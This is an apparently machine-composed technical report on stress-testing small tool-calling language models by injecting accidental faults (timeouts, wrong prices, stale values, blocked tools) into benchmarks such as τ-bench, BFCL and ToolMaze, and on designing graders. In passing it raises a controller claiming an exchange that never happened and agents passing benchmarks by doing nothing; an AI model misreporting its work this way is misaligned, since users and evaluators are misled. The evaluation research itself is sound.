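# Stress-testing small tool-calling models against faulty tool outputs

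## How a controller calls tools and what it sees when one fails

A tool-calling language model can get other programs to do things such as look up an order, move a file or book a flight. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) defines function calling, or tool use, as the ability to invoke external functions in response to a user's query. The language model, called the *controller*, picks a tool and writes a request. The *harness*, an ordinary program around the model, runs the call, and the outcome comes back as text. The controller then reads the outcome and chooses the next step. A *tool result* is whatever text or structured data a call returns.

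To stress-test a controller, a tester deliberately gives it wrong tool results and observes what it does next. A *fault* is any difference between the result a tool returns and the result it would have returned if it were working. This report covers accidental faults that occur in any online service, such as a request timing out, a field being renamed or a stored price going out of date. It does not cover text that an attacker plants in a result to hijack the model.

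### An exchange with working tools

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes the full transcript of a run in which GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, helps a customer exchange a mechanical keyboard. The customer also wants to exchange a thermostat, but the keyboard exchange is a complete task on its own.

Before the customer writes anything, the harness puts the store's policy and a description of each tool into the controller's prompt. The policy contains rules such as "check who the customer is" and "get an explicit yes before changing an order". Each tool description is a *schema*, a structured statement of the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. Here is the schema of the exchange tool, with the descriptions shortened:

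```json
{
  "name": "exchange_delivered_order_items",
  "description": "Swap delivered items for others of the same product type. Once per order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "item_ids": {"type": "array"},
      "new_item_ids": {"type": "array"},
      "payment_method_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_ids", "new_item_ids", "payment_method_id"]
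  }
}
```

The controller sees this description. It does not see the Python function behind it or the database that the function changes.

The customer gives a name and a postcode, and the controller uses one tool to find the matching account and another to fetch the order. The order has arrived, and the keyboard in it cost $272.33. The customer wants a full-size model with clicky switches, preferably with coloured lighting. So the controller writes a structured call:

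```json
{"name": "get_product_details", "arguments": {"product_id": "1656367028"}}
```

The harness parses the call, runs the function and appends the returned text to the conversation. The model then runs again on the whole conversation and produces either another call or a message to the customer.

In this case the result lists twenty keyboards. The one that matches the customer's request exactly is out of stock, but an unlit version is available for $269.16, and the customer accepts it. The controller calls the exchange tool with the order number, the old item, the new item and the credit card. The tool returns the updated order, with the status "exchange requested" and a price difference of −3.17, and the controller tells the customer to expect a $3.17 refund.

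### The same task with a timeout, then with a wrong price

Suppose the product lookup times out. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for injecting faults into existing benchmarks, simulates a timeout by returning the text "Error: request timed out after 30s". The controller sees that line instead of a list of twenty keyboards. The sensible reaction is to make the call again, but nothing in the loop enforces it. The controller may instead hand the customer to a human, ask the customer for an item number, or make one up. Yao and colleagues found that even when every tool worked, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, made 2.08 calls with non-existent identifiers per retail task, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o.

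A timeout on the exchange call itself would be nastier. The controller would read the same line, but in a real shop the exchange might already have gone through, and a careful controller would look the order up before trying again. (In the framework of Chen and colleagues a timed-out call never executes, so a blind retry does no damage there. They say openly that they do not simulate a request that fails halfway.)

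A lookup can also succeed but return a wrong price in the right format. Chen and colleagues create such errors by shifting values by 10 to 25 percent. A 12 percent cut turns $269.16 into $236.86, which looks ordinary because the twenty keyboards really cost between $226.11 and $272.33. The controller promises a refund of $35.47, the customer agrees, and the exchange goes through. The exchange tool then calculates the difference from the database and returns −3.17, a refund of only $3.17. This is the first tool result that contradicts the promise, but the order has already changed, and the store allows one exchange per order.

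A timeout is an *explicit fault*, meaning the controller can see that the call failed. A *silent fault* is a well-formed result whose content is wrong, stale or incomplete, like the wrong price. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls these loud and quiet failures, and cites earlier work in which models over-trusted tools that failed quietly.

Silent faults are hard to detect because the controller can't see the database directly. Yao and colleagues treat a tool call as a function that takes the current state of the database, *s*, and the call, *a*, and returns a new state, *s′*, and an observation, *o*. The controller receives *o* but never *s* or *s′*. In the timeout run, the database stays the same and an error line replaces *o*. In the wrong-price run, the lookup executes normally, but one number in *o* is altered. The string "$236.86" looks the same whether or not the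 price is correct, so the controller can detect the error only by comparing the result with other text in the conversation, with a further call, or with what it learned in training about what such results usually look like.

### Small models as controllers

A *small model* here means one with up to about 10 billion parameters, the numerical weights a model learns in training. There is no agreed boundary. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) uses a range of 1 to 12 billion, occasionally extending it to 20 billion.

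People use small models as controllers because they are cheap and fast, use less energy, and can run on the user's own machine. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, and the survey lists private tool use among its attractions. Sharma and Mehta argue that a controller's work suits a small model because most of it consists of short outputs in a fixed format, and more time goes to orchestration and waiting for other systems than to anything that needs wide knowledge. They estimate a saving of 10 to 30 times for common calls, but that figure deserves some caution because their cost table contains "representative" values that readers are supposed to replace with measurements.

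Part of their case rests on constrained decoding, in which the serving software rules out any next token that would break the schema, so even a small model can hardly produce a malformed call. But faulty tool outputs are part of the model's input, which constrained decoding doesn't affect, so it would have changed nothing in the wrong-price run.

Several limits of small models might matter here, though all are hypotheses that need testing with injected faults. A small model may know less about what values are plausible. It may also lose track of earlier results in a long conversation and so miss a contradiction like the one between $35.47 and $3.17. Sharma and Mehta's survey reserves safety-critical judgements for larger models when conditions differ from those in training, and a tool that starts to fail is arguably a mild case of this. Training may matter more than size, though. The survey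 recommends fine-tuning small models on 10,000 to 50,000 records of *successful* interactions, and a model trained on such records may have seen very few broken tools.

### The environments that testers modify

A tester needs tasks, tools and a way to tell whether a run succeeded. Breaking the tools of an existing benchmark is easier than building a new environment. The environments come from two families of benchmarks.

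The first is the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Its services are Python objects that run locally and keep their state from one call to the next. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which examined the checking code, counts eight services with 128 methods in total: a file system, a trading desk, travel booking, vehicle control, messaging, a Twitter-like network, support tickets and a calculator. It also counts 200 conversations, each in four versions: basic, long-context, missing a function and missing a parameter. These make up the 800 tasks of the suite that *Divergent Paths* (2026) draws on.

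Within a turn, the controller can keep calling tools, and it sees each result before making the next call. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives the limit as 21 calls. The contents of the environment when a run finishes are the run's *end state*. A turn passes if the services end up with the same public contents as in a reference solution and the controller's results include every result that the reference calls produced. *CAREFUL-Bench* points out that this check skips private attributes such as the file system's current directory, so a wrong change of folder goes unnoticed unless a later call exposes it.

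BFCL's user messages are all written before the run begins, so nobody answers the controller's questions. If a tool no longer works and the controller stops to ask what to do, it gets the next scripted message regardless, and the turn fails if the reference solution made changes that the controller has not made. The local Python objects do make fault injection much easier. Kraishan called them directly instead of going through the official harness, and could therefore inject a fault at a chosen step and nowhere else.

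τ-bench replaces the script with a second language model that plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks, over a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow exactly one outcome. The reward is the product of two terms, each 0 or 1: whether the final database matches the annotated one, and whether the controller's messages contain any figures that the customer needed. Since the simulated customer phrases things differently each time, they also report pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all *n* attempts. GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt,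 but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. A tester who injects a fault and sees the run fail therefore cannot conclude much without *clean runs*, runs of the same task with no fault injected.

The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the retail and airline domains and adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too. The controller can switch on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the simulated phone, so the controller has to talk the customer through it. The domain's 114 tasks were sampled from 2,285 machine-composed ones, and success depends on conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Tying the customer to a simulated phone also made the customer more reliable. The customer made errors in 16 percent of the telecom simulations and critical errors in 6 percent, compared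 with 40 and 12 percent in the older retail domain. This matters for testers who use retail, because a customer's error can make a run fail even when the controller did nothing wrong.

In 2024 Yao and colleagues left out models of 7 and 13 billion parameters because the benchmark was too hard for them. Two years later Chen and colleagues tested Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking with all tools working, and it passed 56.1 percent of the τ²-bench retail tasks and 31.5 percent of the BFCL multi-turn tasks. The retail figure is not strictly comparable with GPT-4o's 61 percent, since the simulated customer was a different model. Still, a 4-billion-parameter controller now passes enough retail tasks for faults to noticeably lower its pass rate.

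### Scores that take working tools for granted

Chen and colleagues observe that most tool-use benchmarks assume tool responses are timely, valid, correct and current. The keyboard example shows that the score can be wrong when they are not. In the wrong-price run, the exchange call carries item numbers but no prices, so the database still ends in the correct state. The original task also lists no figures that the controller must report. The run would therefore count as a success, although the customer expects $35.47 and will get $3.17. If the lookup had instead kept failing for the whole conversation, and the controller had rightly passed the customer to a human, the run would have counted as a failure.

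These environments return their own error messages even without added faults. For example, the retail tools return "Error: payment method not found" when a call uses an unknown payment method. That message is true, and the tool is working correctly. When a tester adds faults, the tool result no longer matches the facts, a situation the original scoring never had to handle.

Fault injection is much older than language models. Engineers in dependable computing have long injected faults into systems to see how they cope. Kraishan traces current production practice, known as chaos engineering, back to that work. In chaos engineering, teams introduce controlled failures into live services to find the weak points before customers do. These tests measure whether the system recovers but not whether it noticed the fault, since conventional software has no awareness to measure. A controller's output,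 however, contains an interpretation of the situation, which can be wrong.

The rest of the GPT-4o transcript contains a good example with no injected fault. After the keyboard exchange, the customer asked to exchange the thermostat as well, and the tool returned "Error: non-delivered order cannot be exchanged". This was correct, because the first exchange had changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The result of that call, which showed the new status, was still in the conversation. GPT-4o treated the error as a system mistake and transferred the customer to a human agent, with a note that the order was in fact delivered.

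## Choosing which faults to inject

The timeout and the wrong price in the keyboard exchange differ in more than whether the controller can detect them. A timeout usually goes away when the controller calls again, but a wrong price in a shop's catalogue may come back on every call. The lookup also ran only in the wrong-price case. Testers have to consider these differences separately because they determine what the controller should do.

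### Four questions about a fault

The first two questions are whether the fault announces itself and whether it persists. A *transient fault* goes away on retry, and a *persistent fault* lasts for the whole task. For the keyboard lookup, the combinations look like this:

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "Error: request timed out after 30s", then the list of keyboards on the second call | "HTTP 403 Forbidden" on every call |
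| **Silent** | $236.86 on the first call, $269.16 on the second | $236.86 on every call |

Retrying fixes the timeout but not the 403. It also reveals the price that changes between calls, if the controller has a reason to call the tool twice. A price that is wrong every time is the worst of the four faults, because repeated calls return the same value and the error can only be found by checking a different source.

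Testers implement fault persistence in different ways. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses transient faults, which clear with probability 0.5 on retry, and persistent faults, which never clear, so the controller has to switch tools, find other data or report that the information is unavailable. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for linking models to tools), adds intermittent faults. These come and go in bursts, so one successful call is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

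The other two questions are whether the call executed, and whether the fault changes the real state or only the output the controller receives. They matter a great deal for an exchange or a payment, but hardly at all for a lookup, which changes nothing. In the framework of Chen and colleagues, every explicit fault stops the call, as the timeout did, and every silent fault alters only the returned text, as the wrong price did. This leaves out exchanges that go through although the tool reports a timeout, and exchanges that never happen although the tool reports success. A controller can detect the second kind only by looking up the order afterwards.

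Some faults change the real state. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of silent tool errors in online shopping, includes corrupted tool inputs as well as outputs. If a fault swaps the item number passed to an exchange call, the shop records the wrong item. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* produces some of its explicit faults in the environment itself, for example by removing all permissions from a file before the run so that the operating system refuses access. Faults that leave the state unchanged are the simplest to interpret, because the fault itself cannot have caused a wrong end state. Kraishan checks on every task that corrupting a value does not change the environment.

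### The nine faults of BENCH2ROBUST

Chen and colleagues, at Amazon, use six explicit faults and three silent ones. They give the controller general recovery rules instead of a set response to each fault. Under these rules, the controller should retry a failed tool at least once, confirm every field from actual tool results before an irreversible step, and transfer the customer only after exhausting retries and alternatives. The responses below are based on those rules and ordinary engineering practice.

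| Fault | What the controller receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | Repeat a lookup. If the call was meant to change something, check the record first. |
| Rate limit | HTTP 429, too many requests | Wait or do other work, then repeat the call. |
| Server error | HTTP 500, 502 or 503 | Repeat once or twice, then try another tool. |
| Malformed response | Garbled text, or JSON that does not parse | Discard it and repeat the call. Do not salvage figures from fragments. |
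| Authorisation error | HTTP 401 or 403 | Use another permitted tool or hand over. |
| Schema drift | A message about an unknown or missing field | Correct the arguments and call again. |
| Partial data | A normal-looking result with critical fields empty | Treat the fields as unknown. Fetch them again or elsewhere. |
| Stale value | An outdated status, such as "pending" for a delivered order | Compare it with the customer's account and other results before acting. |
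| Factual error | Numbers shifted by 10 to 25 percent | Check a second source before promising or changing anything. |

Retrying works more often in the simulation than the right-hand column suggests. Each call draws its fault independently, and by default 60 percent of calls come back clean, so an identical call after an authorisation error will probably work. After two faults in a row on the same tool, the injector always lets the next call through. A controller that tries every call up to three times can therefore get past any of these six error messages without using its content. Retrying fails only when the framework blocks a tool for the whole episode, through a separate mechanism. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* treats authorisation errors and malformed output as persistent, which for authorisation is closer to real life. A tester who wants to know whether the controller uses its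 error messages should do the same, and should make schema drift last until the controller corrects its arguments.

Partial data are hard to classify as a silent fault. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) counts a missing field among the problems that are often visible from the result itself, and a controller can detect that a list of payment methods is empty. But it can't distinguish a fault from a customer who has no payment method on file.

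The term "schema drift" is also ambiguous. For this fault, Chen and colleagues return an error and run nothing. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for reproducing faults in tool-using models, renames or removes a field, so the controller may misread the altered structure without any warning. Tests with this label can measure quite different abilities, so a tester should record the exact injected text.

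The wording of an explicit fault also matters, because a message like "Unknown field" identifies something the controller can fix, while a bare HTTP 500 does not. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks in realistic applications, found no significant correlation between a model's success rate and how often its calls raised errors. It suggests this is because error messages can help a model work out how a tool behaves. Those errors probably came largely from the models' own bad calls, but an injected message that describes the problem is likely to be easier to handle for the same reason.

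A tester who reuses an existing set of faults will also miss whatever that set leaves out. Chen and colleagues compared nine other robustness projects. By their count, seven included timeouts, one included authorisation errors and none included stale values. The last figure is a little unfair to *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a planning benchmark with many tools, some of which return values from an outdated cache. This is useful to test, but the fault isn't silent, because each such tool's description explains why the tool is unreliable and the controller can avoid it by reading the description.

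### Classes taken from logs: AgentNoiseBench

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated their failures rather than deriving them from incidents. For *AgentNoiseBench* (ICML 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues started from logs of people working with tool-using models. They annotated the logs by hand, counted the problems, and kept those that were both common and harmful, which gave them five classes of noise from users and five from tools. Their description of this step gives no counts, so readers can't check the ranking.

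A language model writes the individual faults, rather than the team taking them from the logs. To choose the model's prompt, the team searched for the one that most lowered the performance of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, while leaving each task solvable. They then used that prompt unchanged for every controller. The examples are therefore deliberately close to the worst case, although the classes they belong to reflect how tools fail in practice.

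The team injected this noise into τ²-bench, a second interactive benchmark called VitaBench, and two sets of search questions. They ran 24 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, with four attempts per task. None is known to be small. Accuracy fell by 20.8 percent on average, and noise from tools did more harm than noise from users. GPT-4.1's accuracy on τ²-bench, for instance, fell from 56 percent to 50 with user noise and to 30 with tool noise. For most models, noise in the middle of a run hurt more than noise near the beginning or end.

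The table gives the retail results by class, as simple averages over the 16 model configurations that Wang and colleagues list. The clean average is 72 percent. The examples come from their airline lookup, where the true record shows an economy ticket with one bag.

| Class | Example | Pass rate (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | "Service unavailable", HTTP 503 | 32 | 40 |
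| Incomplete response | Cabin class and number of paid bags missing | 39 | 33 |
| Erroneous output | First class, three bags | 48 | 24 |
| Misleading signal | A note that passengers can often bring extra bags free | 52 | 20 |
| Redundant information | Added timestamps, log number and debugging text | 65 | 7 |

The misleading note contains false reassurance rather than a command. Instructions that an attacker hides in a tool result, which *AgentCheck* classifies as a security issue, need a separate test.

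The most visible fault did the most damage, perhaps partly because it persisted across calls. The fault classes don't specify persistence, so it is unclear whether a second call would have cleared the 503 error. The scoring probably contributed too, because a benchmark can pass a controller that accepted a false value, as in the wrong-price run, but a controller that never obtains the data can hardly finish the task.

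The figures for the other domains may be unreliable. In the airline results, the scores for redundant tool output equal the scores for redundant *user* instructions in 15 of 16 configurations, which is unlikely if they came from two separate experiments. In the in-store domain, all 16 scores for redundant output match the clean scores exactly. In one of the search sets, three different models have identical rows. These look like copying errors. The retail results show no such duplication. In retail, incomplete responses are the second most harmful class, although the paper's main text calls their effect relatively mild.

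### Classes taken from a scheme: ToolBench-X

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose faults more systematically in *Beyond Function Calling*. They identified five hazards for their benchmark, ToolBench-X, by asking where a tool's observed behaviour can differ from its expected behaviour. The accuracies below are averages over the twelve models they tested.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | Way to recover | Accuracy (%) |
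|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, e.g. renamed fields or different units | Map the observed behaviour back to the documented one | 42 |
| Invocation error | Software between controller and tool drops or alters arguments | Check the required inputs and rebuild the call | 26 |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | Retry a limited number of times, then fall back | 33 |
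| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unusual form | Extract the value and convert it | 58 |
| Cross-source conflict | Tools disagree or return incomplete evidence | Check each source and reconcile them | 32 |

A language model wrote the tasks and the Python tools, then added one kind of hazard to each task's tools. Five reviewers spent 800 person-hours checking the results, and an automatic check confirmed that the right answer could still be reached. The final set has 1,106 tasks and 4,956 tools.

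The best of the twelve models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 percent. The smallest with a published size, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, solved 40.3 percent. With 30 billion parameters, it isn't a small model, but it runs at roughly the speed of one because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

The table shows accuracy under each hazard, not the drop from a clean run. Each task carries only a hazard that suits its structure, and Tian and colleagues don't report clean scores by hazard, so invocation errors may look hard partly because they occur in harder tasks. They made the clean comparison only on a sample of 200 tasks with five models, where working tools raised accuracy by about 35 to 50 points.

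On the same sample, they told a model what was wrong with the tools after it had failed, which raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds without that information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points, so they conclude that most failures come from not recognising the hazard. This is plausible, but their instructions limit the controller to one unguided retry per failed tool when it has no hint, so some of the gain from the hint may come from retrying more freely.

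The two schemes complement each other as guides to choosing faults. Tian and colleagues' hazards help identify what could break in each part of a system, and Wang and colleagues' classes describe what the controller would then read.

### Noise that is not an error

Unlike the other faults in these lists, redundant information and output drift leave the right answer in the result, so the controller should find it and carry on. These two faults test for false alarms rather than missed faults. A controller that distrusts every unusual result might score very well on corrupted prices but be useless in a shop whose tools return a lot of clutter.

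Irrelevant fields lowered large models' scores by about 7 points in the retail figures above. They may not account for the whole drop, because the published example of redundant output also omits the number of paid bags, which the clean record contains. *The Tool Decathlon* treats overlong tool outputs as a separate difficulty from failed calls. Inconsistent formats are the mildest hazard in ToolBench-X, where Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct handled 61.7 percent of the tasks with that hazard and GPT-4o handled 52.7 percent.

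None of these studies isolates the effect on small models. Wang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues tested no small models, and Chen and colleagues tested models of 4 and 8 billion parameters but did not inject this kind of noise. Long, cluttered results could plausibly hurt a small model more than a large one, but that is a guess.

### Picking a set

Fault selection starts with the tools' logs and documentation. Logs show which tools time out and for how long. Documentation lists error codes, rate limits and optional fields, and version histories show which fields the developers have renamed. Wang and colleagues' two criteria, how common a problem is and how much harm it does, work well for ranking the candidates. For a new tool, published incident reports on similar services can substitute for the missing history.

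Error logs miss silent faults such as a wrong price, which raises no error. A tester can find these faults by comparing stored tool results with the source database, or by asking how old a cached value may get. *RITE* takes its forms of silent error partly from research on data quality, and they are a useful checklist: a wrong category, a wrong attribute, a wrong number, and an outdated value. The factual errors in BENCH2ROBUST cover only wrong numbers.

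For each candidate, the tester then answers the four questions and writes down how the controller should respond. If two candidates have the same answers and the same correct response, as HTTP 500 and 502 do, the tester needs only one of them. If nobody can say what the controller should do, the fault isn't ready for use.

The set of faults needs at least one silent fault, because otherwise a model that accepts every tool output can pass. It also needs at least one persistent fault, or a model can pass by repeating every call until it works. Adding a harmless variation, such as a few dozen irrelevant fields, helps avoid rewarding a model that rejects outputs indiscriminately.

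Some fault types should appear only in the final test. Holding back tasks alone can't show whether recovery carries over to an unfamiliar fault. Chen and colleagues evaluate on 402 tasks that were not used in training, but they inject the same nine faults in the same proportions as in training. The reserved types should include a silent fault and an explicit one that calls for a response the controller has not practised.

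For the keyboard shop, a development set might contain a timeout on the product lookup, a 403 error that lasts for the whole task while a second tool offers the same data, a price that is wrong only on the first read, and a result padded with irrelevant fields. The tester could save two other faults for the final test, such as a renamed argument in the exchange tool and an order status that stays "pending" every time the controller checks it, although the customer insists that the keyboard has arrived.

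## Choosing tasks with a known way to recover

A randomly injected fault does not determine how the controller should respond. If the keyboard lookup happens to work on the second call, the controller gets credit for blindly repeating it. If the lookup stays broken, a controller that sensibly hands over to a human scores zero. Chen and colleagues' main objection to purely random injection is that the pass rate then reflects luck as well as the controller's choices.

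Averaging over many runs helps only partly. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) keeps tool failures random but supplies workflows that maximise the expected success rate, derived from a Markov decision process (a model in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability). These workflows are a reasonable target for average performance, but even the best one fails on some runs, so a single failed run is weak evidence that the controller chose badly. To judge single runs, the tester has to know whether each task can still be completed after a tool fails.

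### Retry, switch or stop

Chen and colleagues decide this before the run begins, by assigning each task to one of three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the injector blocks for the whole task | What the controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing | Repeat the failed call |
| Switch | One of several equivalent tools or paths | Get the same information another way |
| Impossible | Every path that could complete the task | Stop and hand over |

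Every call to a blocked tool fails without running the tool. The nine random faults still affect the other tools, up to five times per task. The controller has to infer what is happening from the replies.

The switch scenario requires a second way to complete the task, which many benchmark tasks lack. Chen and colleagues therefore added five tools to the 16 in the retail domain of τ²-bench. For example, if the injector blocks lookup by product number, the controller can search for a keyboard by name. For BFCL, they used existing equivalent tools.

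A replacement tool may not return the same information as the original. One of the added tools, for example, returns a summary of all the customer's orders, while the tool it replaces returns one order in detail. Chen and colleagues therefore tell the controller to check that the replacement supplied every field it needs. A tester should also complete each task once with the replacement tool before counting it as solvable.

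Extra routes make a noticeable difference. With faults switched on, Qwen3-4B-Thinking passed 20.1 percent of 402 held-out retail tasks with the ordinary tools and 31.9 percent with the five extra ones. Some of its failures with the ordinary tools were probably due to a lack of options rather than skill. Chen and colleagues report results by domain and fault type but not by scenario, so it's unclear how often the model switched routes when it had to.

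### Why the impossible tasks went unscored

Chen and colleagues trained on all three scenarios but evaluated only on tasks that a controller could still complete. They left impossible tasks out of the evaluation because the existing graders pass a run only if it completes the task, and because they feared that rewarding the controller for stopping would teach it to give up early. The second concern is a good reason to keep such a reward out of training, but the controller doesn't learn during evaluation, so a separate grader could have scored the impossible tasks there.

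Nobody knows whether the trained model hands over at the right time. Impossible tasks made up 10 percent of the fourth training phase and 25 percent of the fifth. The 4-billion-parameter model handed over in 23.7 percent of runs before it met impossible tasks and in 33.3 percent in later phases. Chen and colleagues rightly present this only as a training diagnostic. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, a rate of 33.3 percent would fit a model that handed over on all of them and on 11 percent of the solvable tasks, or one that handed over on half of the impossible tasks and 28 percent of the solvable ones. The overall rate also doesn't show what the model told the customer, such as whether it claimed to have made an exchange that never happened.

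### Building the routes before the request

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark whose tasks are designed with recovery routes. The team wrote by hand 270 simulated tools modelled on real services. Of these, 78 fetch information, 69 transform it, and 123 perform an action such as sending an email. The team also defined 126 groups of interchangeable tools or sequences of tools.

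To make a task, a language model picks tools and joins them into a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a tool call, each arrow carries the output of one call to a later one, and no path loops back on itself. The graphs come in four levels:

| Level | Structure | Average path length (calls) | Valid paths per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain with no alternatives | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | A step with a substitute tool or short sequence | 5.8 | 2 |
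| C3 | A step that two different multi-tool sequences can perform | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such steps in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

On average, a C3 task has no more valid paths than a C2 task. Switching paths is harder in a C3 task because the controller has to replace a whole sequence of calls instead of one.

Automatic checks confirm that the graph has no loops and matches its level, and a second language model checks that each output makes sense as the next input. The team then lists every valid path and marks the shortest as the default. Only then, a language model writes the user's request, such as asking for the price of Apple shares when the user's account is in euros. Another model sees only the request and reconstructs the tool dependencies. If these dependencies don't match the graph, the team discards the task.

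This order is useful because a request written first may have solutions that nobody listed, and the grader would then mark an unexpected recovery as a failure. Zhu and colleagues' set of paths, which they call provably complete, is complete only relative to the 126 groups they defined, so any substitute they overlooked would be missing.

ToolMaze attaches each fault to a group of alternative tools, because a controller could miss a fault in one particular tool by happening to choose another. The fault affects whichever tool in the group the controller calls first and leaves the others working. In C4 tasks, each group can produce its own fault. ToolMaze has 400 base tasks, 100 per level. Each has a clean version and four faulty ones (explicit or silent, transient or persistent), for a total of 2,000 instances.

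Silent faults need an extra rule, because a controller can only recover from an error it has some chance of noticing. Zhu and colleagues told the model that writes the false outputs to make them detectable by common sense or basic logic, without outside verification. Examples include a negative price and a count of ten next to an empty list. The rule keeps C1 tasks fair, since they offer no second tool for comparison, but it excludes errors like the 12 percent price cut in the keyboard shop.

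### When the second route is hard to find

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether controllers can find a backup plan in a library of 4,450 functions. Each of its 830 questions has at least two known solutions that use different functions.

The tasks come from Spider, a dataset that pairs plain-language questions with database queries. Each task uses a query that contains a smaller query, because these split naturally into steps. For example, one question asks for the employee numbers and salaries of the people who report to Shelley. One function answers it in a single call. Alternatively, the controller can use a second function to look up Shelley's employee number, 205, and pass it to a third that lists her staff. The functions have meaningless names such as "function_987", so the controller has to find them with a search tool and read their documentation.

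To force a failure, the environment disables the first correct function that the controller tries. From then on, that function returns an error saying that it is unavailable and that the controller should try a different one. The fault is therefore explicit and persistent, and the message even contains the right advice. Accuracy still fell by more than a third for every model:

| Model | Accuracy without failures (%) | Accuracy with a forced failure (%) | Relative loss (%) |
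|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 64.0 | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 42.3 | 23.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 64.1 | 35.3 | 44.9 |

In 53 to 66 percent of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the search results, so much of the loss may come from poor searching rather than a failure to switch. To separate these two causes, Wang, Hager and colleagues removed the search tool and put the necessary functions directly in the prompt, along with a varying number of *distractors*, functions unrelated to the question.

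A forced failure hardly hurt Qwen2.5 when the prompt contained only the three relevant functions, but with about 80 distractors, its accuracy under forced failures fell below 40 percent, close to its result with the search tool. Gemini failed 211 runs with three functions and 510 with 81, and the share of failed runs in which it never used a correct function that was in its prompt rose from 33 to 55 percent. Tests with three tools and with 81 therefore measure rather different abilities, so a tester should report the number of tools along with the score.

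The length of the backup solution mattered less. Most models did about as well when it took several calls as when it took one, and Llama 3.1 did far better with several (40.0 against 14.5 percent). This may be an effect of the design, because the controller's first choice determines which solution remains. A controller left with the single-call solution had started with the piecemeal route, perhaps because it had never found the direct function. Vague questions don't explain the losses either, since Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 still lost about a third of their accuracy when Wang, Hager and colleagues added clarifying hints.

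They also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen2.5, and published the results as a chart without exact values, so the results show only trends for small models. Larger models were generally more accurate, except that a Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters did worse than the next smaller one because it often ignored formatting instructions. Every size lost accuracy under forced failures, and resilience did not improve with size. The models tested are older, and the team did not fully test reasoning models.

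In a final experiment, Wang, Hager and colleagues supplied only distractors, so no solution existed. Llama 3.3 often gave up before it ran out of turns, while Qwen2.5 generally continued. The experiment measured how long the models kept trying, which is not quite the same as measuring whether they refused correctly.

### One currency lookup, three failures

Suppose a controller has to put the euro price of the $269.16 keyboard on an invoice. It has two equivalent tools. `get_exchange_rate` returns the rate, and `convert_currency` returns the converted amount. The correct price is €242.24 at an invented rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar.

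| Failure | What the tools return | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | `get_exchange_rate` times out once, then returns 0.90 | Call it again or use `convert_currency`, then invoice €242.24 |
| Persistent | `get_exchange_rate` returns HTTP 403 on every call, but `convert_currency` works | Use `convert_currency`, then invoice €242.24 |
| Total | Both tools return HTTP 403 on every call | Leave the invoice unchanged and report that the euro price is unavailable |

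Under the transient failure, a grader that requires a retry would penalize a valid switch. Under the total failure, the likely mistake is using an exchange rate remembered from training. The resulting price would look plausible, so the grader has to check that the amount on the invoice came from a tool.

A silent fault in the same task is fair only if the controller has a way to detect it. If `get_exchange_rate` returns 9.0, the price becomes €2,422.44, which is absurd for this keyboard. If it returns 0.95, the price is €255.70, and the controller can find the error only by trying the other tool. If both tools take the same wrong rate from the same source, the controller can't detect the error, and the tester should leave that version out.

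### Giving credit for stopping

A grader that checks only whether the invoice is unchanged would also pass a controller that did nothing. τ-bench already has this problem. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that returns immediately passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passes, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged and requires no particular text. Adding impossible tasks graded the same way would raise that agent's pass rate further.

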